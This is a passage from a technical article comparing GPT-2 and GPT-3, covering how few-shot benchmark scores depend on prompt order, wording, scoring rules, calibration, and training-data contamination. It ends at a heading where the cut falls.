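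*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, gives a well-known explanation of why GPT-2 seemed unable to learn from examples. It says the 1.5-billion-parameter model "apparently was too small or shallow", or had not trained long enough on enough data. GPT-3's 1.3-billion-parameter model is smaller than GPT-2 and has half as many layers (24 against 48), yet 64 demonstrations raised its score on WebQuestions from 4.6% to 19.6%. A small, shallow network can evidently use examples, so GPT-2 was more likely held back by too little training or the wrong text.

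### The models called GPT-3

Outside researchers who wanted to run both models depended on OpenAI's paid service for GPT-3, which did not always offer the model described in the paper. The name "GPT-3" was also ambiguous from the start, because Brown and colleagues use it both for the 175-billion-parameter model alone and as a prefix for all eight sizes, from "GPT-3 Small" upwards. Their "GPT-3 XL" is the 1.3-billion-parameter model, while "GPT-2 XL" is the usual name for the full GPT-2.

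The service offered four models: Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Davinci was the 175-billion-parameter model, but OpenAI did not at first publish the sizes of the others, and many researchers assumed that Ada, the smallest, had 2.7 billion parameters. In 2021 the research group EleutherAI compared the four models' test scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. Ada's scores matched those of the 350-million-parameter model, Babbage's matched those of the 1.3-billion model, and Curie's matched those of the 6.7-billion model.

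In early 2022 OpenAI made instruction-tuned models the default. It had trained these further on written examples of how to follow instructions and on people's rankings of the models' answers. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A zero-shot score for "GPT-3" from 2022 or later may come from a fine-tuned model, and in that case it is weak evidence of what the original could do from a bare instruction.

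### GPT-2 and GPT-3 under one protocol

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 the same prompts. They used eleven text-classification datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or sorting news stories by topic. For nine of the datasets, the prompt contained four demonstrations, which fit in GPT-2's context window. Because the order of the demonstrations changes the result, they averaged over 24 orders of each of five sets of examples. With the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, they tried only 12 orders of two sets to save money.

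Averaged over the eleven datasets, GPT-2 and the smaller of the two GPT-3 models were about equally accurate, at 61.8% and 62.0%. Neither was consistently better, as GPT-2 beat the smaller GPT-3 on seven datasets but lost by 20 points on one of the others. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 80.6%, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 39.2%.

The meaning of this tie depends on which GPT-3 model was tested. Lu and colleagues label the smaller GPT-3 as having 2.7 billion parameters. If that is right, GPT-3 did no better than GPT-2 on these tasks despite its extra training, wider range of text and nearly twice as many parameters. But if the model was Ada and EleutherAI's estimate is correct, a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 equalled a GPT-2 more than four times its size. That would agree with the CoQA result, where the 350-million-parameter model also matched GPT-2.

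Lu and colleagues also show that GPT-2 can use demonstrations. On film reviews, its accuracy exceeded 90% with four examples in a favourable order, comparable to models trained on more than 60,000 labelled reviews. Its average over all orders was only 66.8%, so a user who tried only one prompt could easily have concluded that GPT-2 couldn't do the task. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 alongside three sizes of GPT-3 and traced much of GPT-3's instability to a bias towards certain answers. Correcting for that bias raised the average accuracy of both GPT-2 and GPT-3.

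Models of the same size can differ for reasons unrelated to the GPT-2 and GPT-3 designs, so parameter count is a poor guide to which of two small models will do better on a given task. *Understanding BLOOM* (Dakle, Rallabandi and Raghavan, 2022) used Zhao and colleagues' method to compare GPT-2 with small versions of BLOOM, an open model whose training text covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The BLOOM models were on average about 7% more accurate than GPT-2 and GPT-Neo (an open imitation of GPT-3) at extracting a film director's or airline's name from a sentence. But after fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks, a medium-sized GPT-2 did better than BLOOM on almost all of them.

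Models far smaller than 175 billion parameters also learn from their context, in a more basic sense. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Even models with only two layers showed a clear improvement. It appeared early in training, together with parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. This measure is not the same as few-shot accuracy, and a two-layer model can't answer trivia questions however many examples it gets.

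### What grows with size

Brown and colleagues report that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grows with model size, and they suggest that larger models are better at learning from the prompt. On SuperGLUE, demonstrations raised the average score by 10 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and by 15 for the 175-billion-parameter model. The pattern is much less uniform on individual tasks. Each cell below gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score, from the paper's appendix.

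| Task | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing inserted symbols from a word | 0.0 → 4.2 | 0.9 → 27.3 | 8.3 → 67.2 |
| WebQuestions | 4.6 → 19.6 | 8.2 → 33.5 | 14.4 → 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | 4.4 → 9.7 | 7.8 → 21.0 | 14.6 → 29.9 |
| TriviaQA | 19.7 → 32.1 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 64.3 → 71.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 3.1 → 31.1 | 21.8 → 36.6 | 21.2 → 39.2 |
| HellaSwag | 54.7 → 54.9 | 70.9 → 71.3 | 78.9 → 79.3 |

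The symbol puzzle best fits the claim that demonstrations help larger models more. They raised the score by four points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and by 59 in the 175-billion-parameter model. WebQuestions and Natural Questions also fit if the gain is measured in points, but on Natural Questions demonstrations roughly doubled or tripled the score at every size, so the proportional gain did not grow. On TriviaQA the gap shrank to seven points in the largest model, which got most of its correct answers even without demonstrations. French-to-English translation had its widest gap at 1.3 billion parameters, where the zero-shot score was close to zero. HellaSwag had no gap at any size, although accuracy rose by 24 points with model size.

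Larger models hold more knowledge, which raises scores in every column, and on some tasks they also gain more from each demonstration. According to *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, an essay sceptical of scaling, a bigger model mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have, making them more robust and easier to bring out. That fits the results on HellaSwag, TriviaQA and Lu and colleagues' classification tasks rather well. It is harder to apply to the symbol puzzle, on which the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored exactly zero without demonstrations and 4% with a hundred.

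### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The steepest rises are in arithmetic. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers with 50 demonstrations in the prompt.

| Task | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 4.50 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 0.35 | 1.05 | 9.20 | 94.2 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 2.85 | 6.10 | 7.05 | 29.2 |
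| Adding four-digit numbers | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 25.5 |

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. GPT-3's arithmetic is one of the paper's examples. Few people would have guessed the fourth column of the subtraction row from the first three.

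Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reply that many such jumps come from how researchers score answers. The GPT-3 paper's test items include 556 plus 497, which equals 1053. A model that forgets to carry once might write 1043, and exact-match scoring gives that answer zero, the same as a random word. Brown and colleagues did notice carrying errors of this kind.

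Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact-match scoring, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. The subtraction scores above correspond to a p of about 0.15 at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.45 at 13 billion and 0.98 at 175 billion. Each step multiplies the size by ten or a little more, so accuracy per digit climbs fairly steadily while the exact-match score goes from almost 0% to almost 100%. This calculation is only an illustration, since some answers are shorter and one token can hold several digits. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored real arithmetic answers from OpenAI's models by how far each was from the correct string, the jumps became smooth curves.

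Their other objection is that the tests are too small to distinguish a model with a little skill from one with none. Brown and colleagues used 2,000 problems for each arithmetic task, so a score of 0.05% is a single correct answer.

Strict scoring does not explain every jump, though. On LAMBADA with 15 demonstrations, accuracy rose from 57.0% at 1.3 billion parameters to 78.1% at 2.7 billion, and perplexity, which gives partial credit, fell from 7.5 to 2.9. With no demonstrations, accuracy rose only from 63.6% to 67.1%. The larger model was much better at picking up the fill-in-the-blank format from the examples. Few-shot accuracy did not rise steadily with size, however, as the 760-million-parameter model did better than the 1.3-billion one.

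A model that gets most digits right is still useless to someone who needs correct sums, so the jump in the exact-match score is a real improvement for that user. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument matters more to anyone forecasting the next model, because a smoother measure could have given some warning of the jump. The evidence for GPT-3 is thin because most of the rise in arithmetic happened between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and Brown and colleagues trained no models between those sizes.

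## How a prompt is turned into a score

A language model outputs probabilities for the next token. To turn these into a percentage score on a benchmark, researchers decide which solved examples to put in the prompt, how to word it, how to get an answer from the probabilities, and what counts as correct. Changing the scoring rule turned the sudden jump in arithmetic scores into a smooth curve, and the other decisions can change a score just as much.

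### Scoring a multiple-choice question

ARC Challenge is a school science test on which GPT-3 scored 51.5% with demonstrations. In one question, George wants to warm his hands by rubbing them. Which skin surface will produce the most heat: dry palms, wet palms, palms covered with oil or palms covered with lotion? Brown and colleagues began the few-shot prompt with 50 questions drawn at random from the ARC training set, each followed by "Answer:" and the correct answer. They ended it with George's question and another "Answer:".

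To score GPT-3 on a multiple-choice question, the evaluation program appended each of the four options to the prompt in turn and recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each token in that option. The product of these probabilities is P(answer | context), where the context is everything before the option. GPT-3 did not generate an answer, and the prompt did not list the options.

The option with the highest product doesn't simply win, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Brown and colleagues corrected for this in one of two ways:

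per-token score = P(answer | context)^(1/n), where n is the number of tokens in the answer

ratio score = P(answer | context) / P(answer | "Answer:")

The table works out both scores for George's question. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Option | Tokens | Probability after the full prompt | Per-token score | Probability after "Answer:" alone | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
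| dry palms | 2 | 0.0200 | 0.141 | 0.000010 | **2,000** |
| wet palms | 2 | **0.0250** | 0.158 | 0.000025 | 1,000 |
| palms covered with oil | 4 | 0.0036 | **0.245** | 0.000006 | 600 |
| palms covered with lotion | 4 | 0.0009 | 0.173 | 0.000003 | 300 |

With these numbers, "wet palms" has the highest uncorrected product, "palms covered with oil" has the highest per-token score, and "dry palms", the right answer, has the highest ratio. The oil option does well per token because "with" is so predictable after "palms covered". GPT-3 might give "palms" a probability of 0.05, "covered" 0.2, "with" 0.9 and "oil" 0.4, so "with" raises the average although it has nothing to do with heat. The ratio measures how much more probable the question makes an answer. "Wet palms" is a more common phrase than "dry palms" to begin with, so its high probability after the question counts for less.

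Brown and colleagues used the per-token score for most multiple-choice tests. For ARC, OpenBookQA (another set of science questions) and the RACE exams, they used the ratio because the ratio gave better results on the development set. Labelled examples therefore helped choose the scoring formula as well as fill the prompt. Many later tests use another format. In MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the prompt usually lists the options with the letters A to D and the model answers with a letter. A model tested that way can compare the options, so its accuracy means something slightly different from GPT-3's on ARC.

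For classification tasks, Brown and colleagues gave the labels meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 0 and 1, and treated them as the options in a multiple-choice question.

### Scoring an answer that the model writes

Translation and open question answering have no answer options to choose from, so GPT-3 had to write its answer. Taking the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable answer, since a likely first token may lead only to unlikely continuations. Brown and colleagues instead used beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel, and kept the four most probable at each step. Multiplying token probabilities favors short answers, so they added a length penalty to offset this.

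The program then compared the text with a reference answer. One WebQuestions item asks which school Burne Hogarth established, and the reference is "School of Visual Arts". A model that wrote "School of Visual Arts in New York" would get zero under exact match. Under F1 it would get 73, because four of the answer's seven words match and the answer includes every word of the reference.

The same answers can get very different scores under different measures. In MultiRC, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, a question can have several right answers, and the model judges each candidate answer true or false. GPT-3 scored 30.5% when a question counted as correct only if every judgement was right, but its F1 over the individual judgements was 75.4.

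### What the developers could adjust

When a task had a separate development set, Brown and colleagues tried a few values of K, the number of demonstrations, on that set and ran the best one on the test set, because more demonstrations did not always help. LAMBADA has no training set, so they took its demonstrations from the development set. The original Winograd schemas exist only as one set of 273, so they took the demonstrations from the test itself.

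The GPT-3 researchers also chose the wording of the prompts. The MultiRC prompt opens with the heading "READING COMPREHENSION ANSWER KEY", and the prompt for WSC, SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd schemas, opens with "Final Exam with Answer Key". These headings presumably work because the text under such a heading is usually correct. For WiC, a test of word meaning, the researchers tried several wordings.

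Some of the published scores come from development sets. Brown and colleagues reported test-set results where the test answers were public. Where they were private, GPT-3 was often too large to run on the organisers' server, and the paper gives development-set scores, as it does for HellaSwag and QuAC. For SuperGLUE they submitted only the few-shot answers of the largest model. Its scores on both sets are therefore available, in percentages of correct answers:

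| SuperGLUE task | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| ReCoRD | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| WSC | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| BoolQ | 77.5 | 76.4 |
| MultiRC | 32.5 | 30.5 |
| RTE | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| CB | 82.1 | 75.6 |
| WiC | 55.3 | 49.4 |
| Average over the benchmark | 73.2 | 71.8 |

Chance explains some of these differences. RTE has only 277 development examples, according to *SCENE* (2023), a later paper that uses the dataset. A score of 73% on so few questions has a standard error of 2.7 points, so a gap of 3.9 points is unremarkable. The drop on WiC is more suspicious, because GPT-3 went from five points above guessing on the development set to slightly below it on the test set. A likely explanation is that the prompt wording was chosen for its development score. The best of several wordings tends to be one that was lucky on the development set, and that luck disappears on the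 test set. However, the GPT-3 paper does not say how the final wording was chosen.

A gap of two or three points between GPT-3's development score and another system's test score means little, because the two scores come from different data. Comparisons between GPT-3's own sizes don't have this problem, since all sizes were scored on the same data.

### Fresh examples for every question

For GPT-3's SuperGLUE score "with 32 demonstrations", Brown and colleagues drew a new random set of 32 examples for each question in six of the eight tasks. The score therefore doesn't measure what a user would get by labelling only 32 examples.

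Few-shot evaluation on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, uses all or very nearly all of the labelled training set. BoolQ has 9,427 training examples and 3,270 development examples. With 32 demonstrations per question, one pass over the development set needs 3,270 × 32 = 104,640 demonstrations, so each training example appears about 11 times on average. The probability that a given example never appears is (1 − 32/9,427)^3,270, or about 1 in 67,000. The test set is about the same size as the development set, so the same holds for the published score of 76.4%.

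Drawing fresh examples for every question gives GPT-3 no unfair help on any single question, since its parameters stay fixed and each prompt contains only 32 examples. But it changes what the score measures. Let a(S) be GPT-3's accuracy when every prompt contains the same set S of 32 examples. A user who labels 32 examples gets a(S) for that one set, while the published score estimates the average of a(S) over all the sets a user might have labelled. Suppose, as an invented extreme case, that half of all sets gave 66% and the other half 86%. The published score would be 76%, give or take less than a point of noise from the draws, but each user would get either 66% or 86%.

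Label balance is one source of such luck. According to *BoolQ* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, 62.31% of the training answers are "yes". A random set of 32 examples usually contains between 15 and 25 "yes" answers, and GPT-3 is biased towards the answer that appears more often in its prompt. For MultiRC and WSC, Brown and colleagues used one set of 32 examples for all the questions, so those two scores depend partly on which examples were drawn.

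### The order of the examples

Accuracy also depends on the order of the examples in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues gave the smallest of their three GPT-3 models two film reviews as examples, a negative one followed by a positive one, and it classified 88.5% of new reviews correctly. When they reversed the order, it classified 51.3% correctly, about what guessing would give. They also tried ten sets of four reviews in all 24 possible orders and found that reordering a set could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

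Lu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 under the same protocol and found that a larger model reduces this variation on some tasks but leaves others unstable. On film reviews, the full GPT-2 averaged 66.8% with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6. But on Subj, where the model sorts sentences into subjective and objective ones, the same GPT-3 averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3. For comparison, fine-tuning a model several times from different random starting points typically changes its accuracy by less than one point.

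An order of demonstrations that works well for one model may work badly for another. Lu and colleagues found an order that gave 88.7% accuracy with the full GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Between their two GPT-3 models, the correlation between the rankings of the 24 orders was only 0.05. Adding demonstrations raised GPT-2's accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation between orders.

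### Bias towards certain answers

Lu and colleagues found that when the examples were in a bad order, the model mostly gave the same label to everything. Zhao and colleagues traced this to three biases. GPT-3 favours answers that are frequent in the prompt, answers near the end of it, and words that were common in its training text.

GPT-3's bias towards answers near the end of the prompt can outweigh its bias towards frequent answers. After three positive reviews and one negative one, in that order, GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. It also favours common words, even without demonstrations. In DBPedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent categories, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". These biases can also make one demonstration worse than none. On DBPedia, the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model in the study fell from 36.0% with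 no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model tended to repeat the category it had just read.

The correction is simple, and Zhao and colleagues call it contextual calibration. They keep the prompt as it is but replace the test input with something empty of content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would call "N/A" positive half the time. With one two-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. They then divide each label's probability by the one it got for the empty input:

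calibrated score of a label = P(label | prompt, test input) / P(label | prompt, "N/A")

If a real review gets 0.60 for "positive" and 0.40 for "negative", the uncorrected answer is positive. Calibration changes the scores to 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer becomes negative. Calibration is similar to the ratio score for ARC, which also divides by the probability of an answer without the question. But calibration computes the denominator with the demonstrations still in the prompt, so it also removes the bias that they introduce.

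On AG News, a test of sorting news stories into four topics, calibration raised the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 61.0% to 85.9% with four demonstrations, and cut the standard deviation between sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. GPT-2 rose from 45.4% to 67.9% on the same test with one demonstration. Calibration helped little where GPT-3 was already doing well, as on film reviews, where accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.3%. A model can therefore get a low few-shot score even if it separates the categories quite well, because it draws the line between them in the wrong place. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, moving the threshold for "positive" from 0.50 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. When Lu and colleagues applied calibration to GPT-2, average accuracy rose a lot, but accuracy still varied widely with the order of the demonstrations.

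### Choosing a prompt without spare examples

Since prompts differ so much, the obvious remedy is to try several and keep the best, which requires labelled examples to test them on. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argue that much "few-shot" research depended on such examples without acknowledgement. They call this tuned few-shot learning, and count GPT-3 as a case of it because its developers used such examples to choose K and the prompt wording. In true few-shot learning, the few examples in the prompt are the only labelled data available, so they must also be used to choose the prompt.

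"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested how well a prompt's wording can be chosen using only a few labelled examples. It used LAMA, a set of facts such as where Dante was born, with 41 types of fact and about 12 candidate wordings for each. The nine models ranged from an 82-million-parameter copy of the smallest GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, and each had five labelled examples. One way of choosing the wording, cross-validation, put four of the examples in the prompt, measured the probability the model gave to the right answer for the fifth, and repeated this with each example left out in turn. The other scored each example using only those before it in the prompt. Both methods averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples so that the result would not depend on one particular order.

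Neither method helped much. The chosen wordings scored 5 to 7 points below the best wording and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, against 9% for a random pick. In the models up to 6.7 billion parameters, the chosen wording beat the average one only about 56% of the time. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly improve the results. The 5-to-7-point gap probably overstates the loss somewhat, because the "best" wording was the one with the highest accuracy on the test questions, and the top score among a dozen candidates is partly due to luck. This bias does not affect the comparison with the average wording.

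Lu and colleagues had more success at choosing an order without labels. They let the model continue each of the 24 prompts, which produced new examples in the same style, and discarded the labels it generated. They then used each prompt to classify these examples and kept the four orders whose predictions were spread most evenly over the categories. GPT-2's average on film reviews rose from 66.8% to 81.8%, and the average relative gain across all models and datasets was 13%. The method works by avoiding prompts that give everything the same label, so it should be less useful when the true categories are very unequal in size. It also did almost nothing for tasks on which GPT-2 scored near chance.

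With a proper development set, it is easy to choose an order for the examples in a prompt. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 128 random orders on development examples. In classification, 16 to 32 orders were enough to reach over 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 development examples worked as well as 1,000. But a user with 250 labelled examples is no longer short of data. Perez and colleagues propose counting every labelled example a method uses and comparing the method with a model trained on the same total. By that rule, the score of a "5-shot" prompt chosen using 250 examples should be compared with that of a model fine-tuned on 255.

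### How far current models depend on the prompt

Most of this work concerns GPT-2 and the original GPT-3, and later models improved unevenly. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, tested three of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models with the three best prompts they could find for each dataset. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a passage, text-davinci-003 averaged an F1 of 66.8 with no demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 9.8 between prompts. One demonstration raised the average to 88.2 and cut the deviation to 1.3. For the slightly older text-davinci-002, one demonstration lowered the average from 78.6 to 58.8 and widened the deviation from 11.0 to 19.6.

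*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that prompt sensitivity drops substantially when a prompt includes one demonstration instead of none. It also finds that larger models and instruction-tuned ones are less sensitive than smaller models and those with pretraining only. However, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which instruction-tuned models still do worse when an instruction is worded in a way they did not see in training, and in which scores differ by up to 76 points between equivalent formats of the same prompt.

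The order of the examples in a prompt now changes accuracy by fewer points than it once did. Li and colleagues gave each model ten sets of examples in ten orders each and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. They tested GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5, and open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. On average, reordering the same examples produced a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the examples produced 2.3. The 2.0 points from reordering is much less than GPT-2's 10.8 on film reviews, though the tasks and the number of demonstrations differ. GPT-5 nano was no steadier than the open models, with 2.3 points from order alone. Li and colleagues did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, so their work doesn't show how much order matters for the strongest systems.

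Formatting can have a much larger effect. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator between demonstrations and changed nothing else. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, all small open models. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Changing the separator could put any of the open models first.

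These ranges are the gaps between the best and worst separators, and few people would separate their examples with question marks. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 characters with a standard deviation of 8.8, so its "?" result was more than four standard deviations below the mean. But ordinary choices such as "#" and "&" also lowered the open models' scores, and larger models were not necessarily less affected. On a test of common-sense questions, the range was 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 29.1 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Line breaks, which Brown and colleagues had used, were among the best separators. Telling the model in the prompt which separator to expect also helped, and raised Qwen's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

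Small changes to a prompt can also change answers to very easy questions. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) tested seven models on whether an item belongs to a short list, for example whether "North" is among the four compass directions. Overall accuracy was high, but only a few of the many wordings got the right answer from every model every time, and some answers changed with the order of the list. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites similar results from 11 classification tasks, in which adding spaces or a polite phrase changed predictions.

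The choice of prompt matters most when comparing models. In a study of 20 models and 39 tasks reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. A lead of a few points on a single prompt may therefore be due to the prompt. The gaps between GPT-2 and the largest GPT-3 on Natural Questions and translation are too wide and consistent for the prompt to explain, but the six-point gap between GPT-2 and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the Winograd schemas is well within the range that a change of format can produce.

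## Test questions in the training data

A language model trained on a large part of the web may have been trained on the questions it is later tested on. Some of its score could then come from memory, and no choice of prompt or scoring rule would reveal that. This problem, called contamination, matters for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 because GPT-3 was trained on far more text and has far more parameters to memorise it with.

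### Matching runs of words

The usual check is to search for runs of words that occur in both the test and the training text. A run of n words is an n-gram, and a text of L words contains L − n + 1 of them. One MMLU question, about a firm that gives its customers longer to pay, has 25 words before the answer options, so it contains eighteen 8-grams. The first two are "increasing the credit period from 30 to 60" and "the credit period from 30 to 60 days". A program looks up each 8-gram in the training text, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Two people rarely write the same eight words in a row by accident, so a match suggests copying.

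Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, ran a similar search over trillions of characters of web text, matching runs of 50 characters rather than runs of words. They found the credit question on a web page with the same four options and the answer. This is a true match, because a model trained on that page could have learned the answer from it. They also found "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a set of common-sense questions, in an unrelated scrap of dialogue, which is a spurious match. Short runs produce many such accidental matches, while long runs miss copies with a few words changed.

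### Overlap in GPT-2's training text

Radford and colleagues stored every 8-gram of WebText in a Bloom filter, a compact table in which a lookup never misses a stored entry. With their settings, a lookup gave a false match less than once in 100 million times. They found that about 1% to 6% of the 8-grams in each of six common next-word tests were in the table, with an average of 3.2%.

Overlap between the test and training data had a small effect on GPT-2's scores. When Radford and colleagues removed every LAMBADA passage that had any overlap with WebText, GPT-2's training data, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%, since only about one passage in 200 overlapped significantly. WebText contained about 15% of the news passages in CoQA, and GPT-2 scored about 3 F1 points higher on those. Radford and colleagues estimate that overlap added 0.5 to 1 point to its CoQA score of 55. GPT-2 could not have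 seen the questions, because CoQA was released after the newest links in WebText.

Ten of the 273 Winograd schemas shared an 8-gram with WebText. Two of those matches were spurious, and only one schema appeared in text that gave away the answer.

### GPT-3's faulty filter

Brown and colleagues tried to remove overlap with the test questions from GPT-3's data before training. Their program searched for 13-grams (sequences of 13 words) that a training document shared with any test or development set, and cut out each match with a 200-character window around it. It discarded documents that these cuts split into more than ten pieces. It ignored 13-grams that occurred in more than ten training documents, since most of these were stock phrases or legal boilerplate. But a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and by the time they discovered it, retraining GPT-3 would have cost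 too much.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" measured how test questions in the training data affected GPT-3's scores. The paper marked a test example as "dirty" if the example shared a run of words with any training document, and scored GPT-3 again on the remaining "clean" examples. For most datasets the run was 8 to 13 words, depending on the length of the examples. If memorization had inflated a score, the clean score should be lower. The table covers the tasks that GPT-2 also took, plus PIQA, a test of everyday physics. The scores come from a separate evaluation with different random demonstrations and, for translation, another version of BLEU, so some differ from GPT-3's main results.

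| Task | Examples marked dirty | Score on all examples | Score on clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 43% | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| CoQA | 64% | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| Natural Questions | 1% | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| English to French | 14% | 39.9 | 40.3 |
| French to English | 14% | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| Winograd schemas | 60% | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| PIQA | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 |

LAMBADA had substantial genuine contamination, yet GPT-3's score barely changed when only the clean examples were counted. PIQA is harder to judge. GPT-3 scored 89.9% on the dirty examples and 79.3% on the clean ones, a gap of about six standard errors, so chance does not explain it. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. Brown and colleagues therefore suspect that the people who wrote PIQA copied some examples from web pages and that those examples are easier. They could not prove this,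 so they marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

Inspection confirmed that 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas were in GPT-3's training text, though in a different format from the one in the prompt. The clean score is based on only 109 schemas and has a standard error of more than 3 points, so the 2.4-point drop is inconclusive. The clean score is still 15 points above GPT-2's 70.7%. The six-point lead of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 over GPT-2 is less secure, because GPT-3's training text contained the 132 schemas, while GPT-2's training data, WebText, had real matches for only eight.

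Comparing scores on clean questions with scores on the full test works poorly when almost every question is flagged as possibly contaminated. Brown and colleagues flagged more than 90% of the questions in three reading tests (QuAC, DROP and SQuAD 2.0), whose passages come from the web. In every match they inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the questions or answers. GPT-3 scored higher on QuAC's 38 clean questions than on the full set, 54.1 against 44.3, but lower on DROP's clean questions, 29.5 against 36.5. Memorization is unlikely to explain either difference. The few clean questions probably differed in kind from the rest, and the same could be true, less visibly, of any clean subset.

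### The next-word tests missing from the comparison

GPT-2 was tested on eight next-word prediction datasets and set records on seven. GPT-3 has scores on only two of the eight. In the table, bits per byte and bits per character give the average penalty in base-2 logarithms. Lower is better for every measure except the percentages.

| Dataset | Measure | Previous best | GPT-2 | GPT-3, zero-shot |
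|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | perplexity | 46.5 | 35.8 | 20.5 |
| LAMBADA | perplexity | 99.8 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| WikiText-2 | perplexity | 39.1 | 18.3 | in training data |
| WikiText-103 | perplexity | 18.3 | 17.5 | in training data |
| enwik8 (Wikipedia) | bits per byte | 0.99 | 0.93 | in training data |
| text8 (Wikipedia) | bits per character | 1.08 | 0.98 | in training data |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | % correct | 85.7 | 93.3 | in training data |
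| One Billion Word | perplexity | 21.8 | 42.2 | largely in training data |

Brown and colleagues had planned to report results on the Wikipedia sets and the Children's Book Test, which asks for a missing word in a passage from a children's book. They could not extract a clean subset because nearly all of the text was also in the training data. Radford and colleagues had earlier faced a milder version of this problem. They found *The Jungle Book*, one of the test books, in WebText, so they used the validation books instead.

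Perplexity is a poor measure of a model's skill on text from its training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on web text plus a known number of copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. They estimated the lowest average loss on MATH that such models could reach with unlimited training on the web text alone. Almost all of the models trained with a single copy of MATH had a lower loss than that. GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia more than three times.

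This leaves Penn Treebank as the only clean comparison on plain text, because it is older than the modern internet. Perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5, which means that GPT-3 gave the correct next word about 1.75 times as much probability as GPT-2 did, on geometric average. That is a large gain, but on one small collection of newspaper text. GPT-3 would very likely have beaten GPT-2 on the Wikipedia sets as well, but the two papers cannot show by how much. Nor can they show whether a bigger general model would have closed the gap on One Billion Word, the one dataset where GPT-2 lost to specialised systems.

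### What word matching misses

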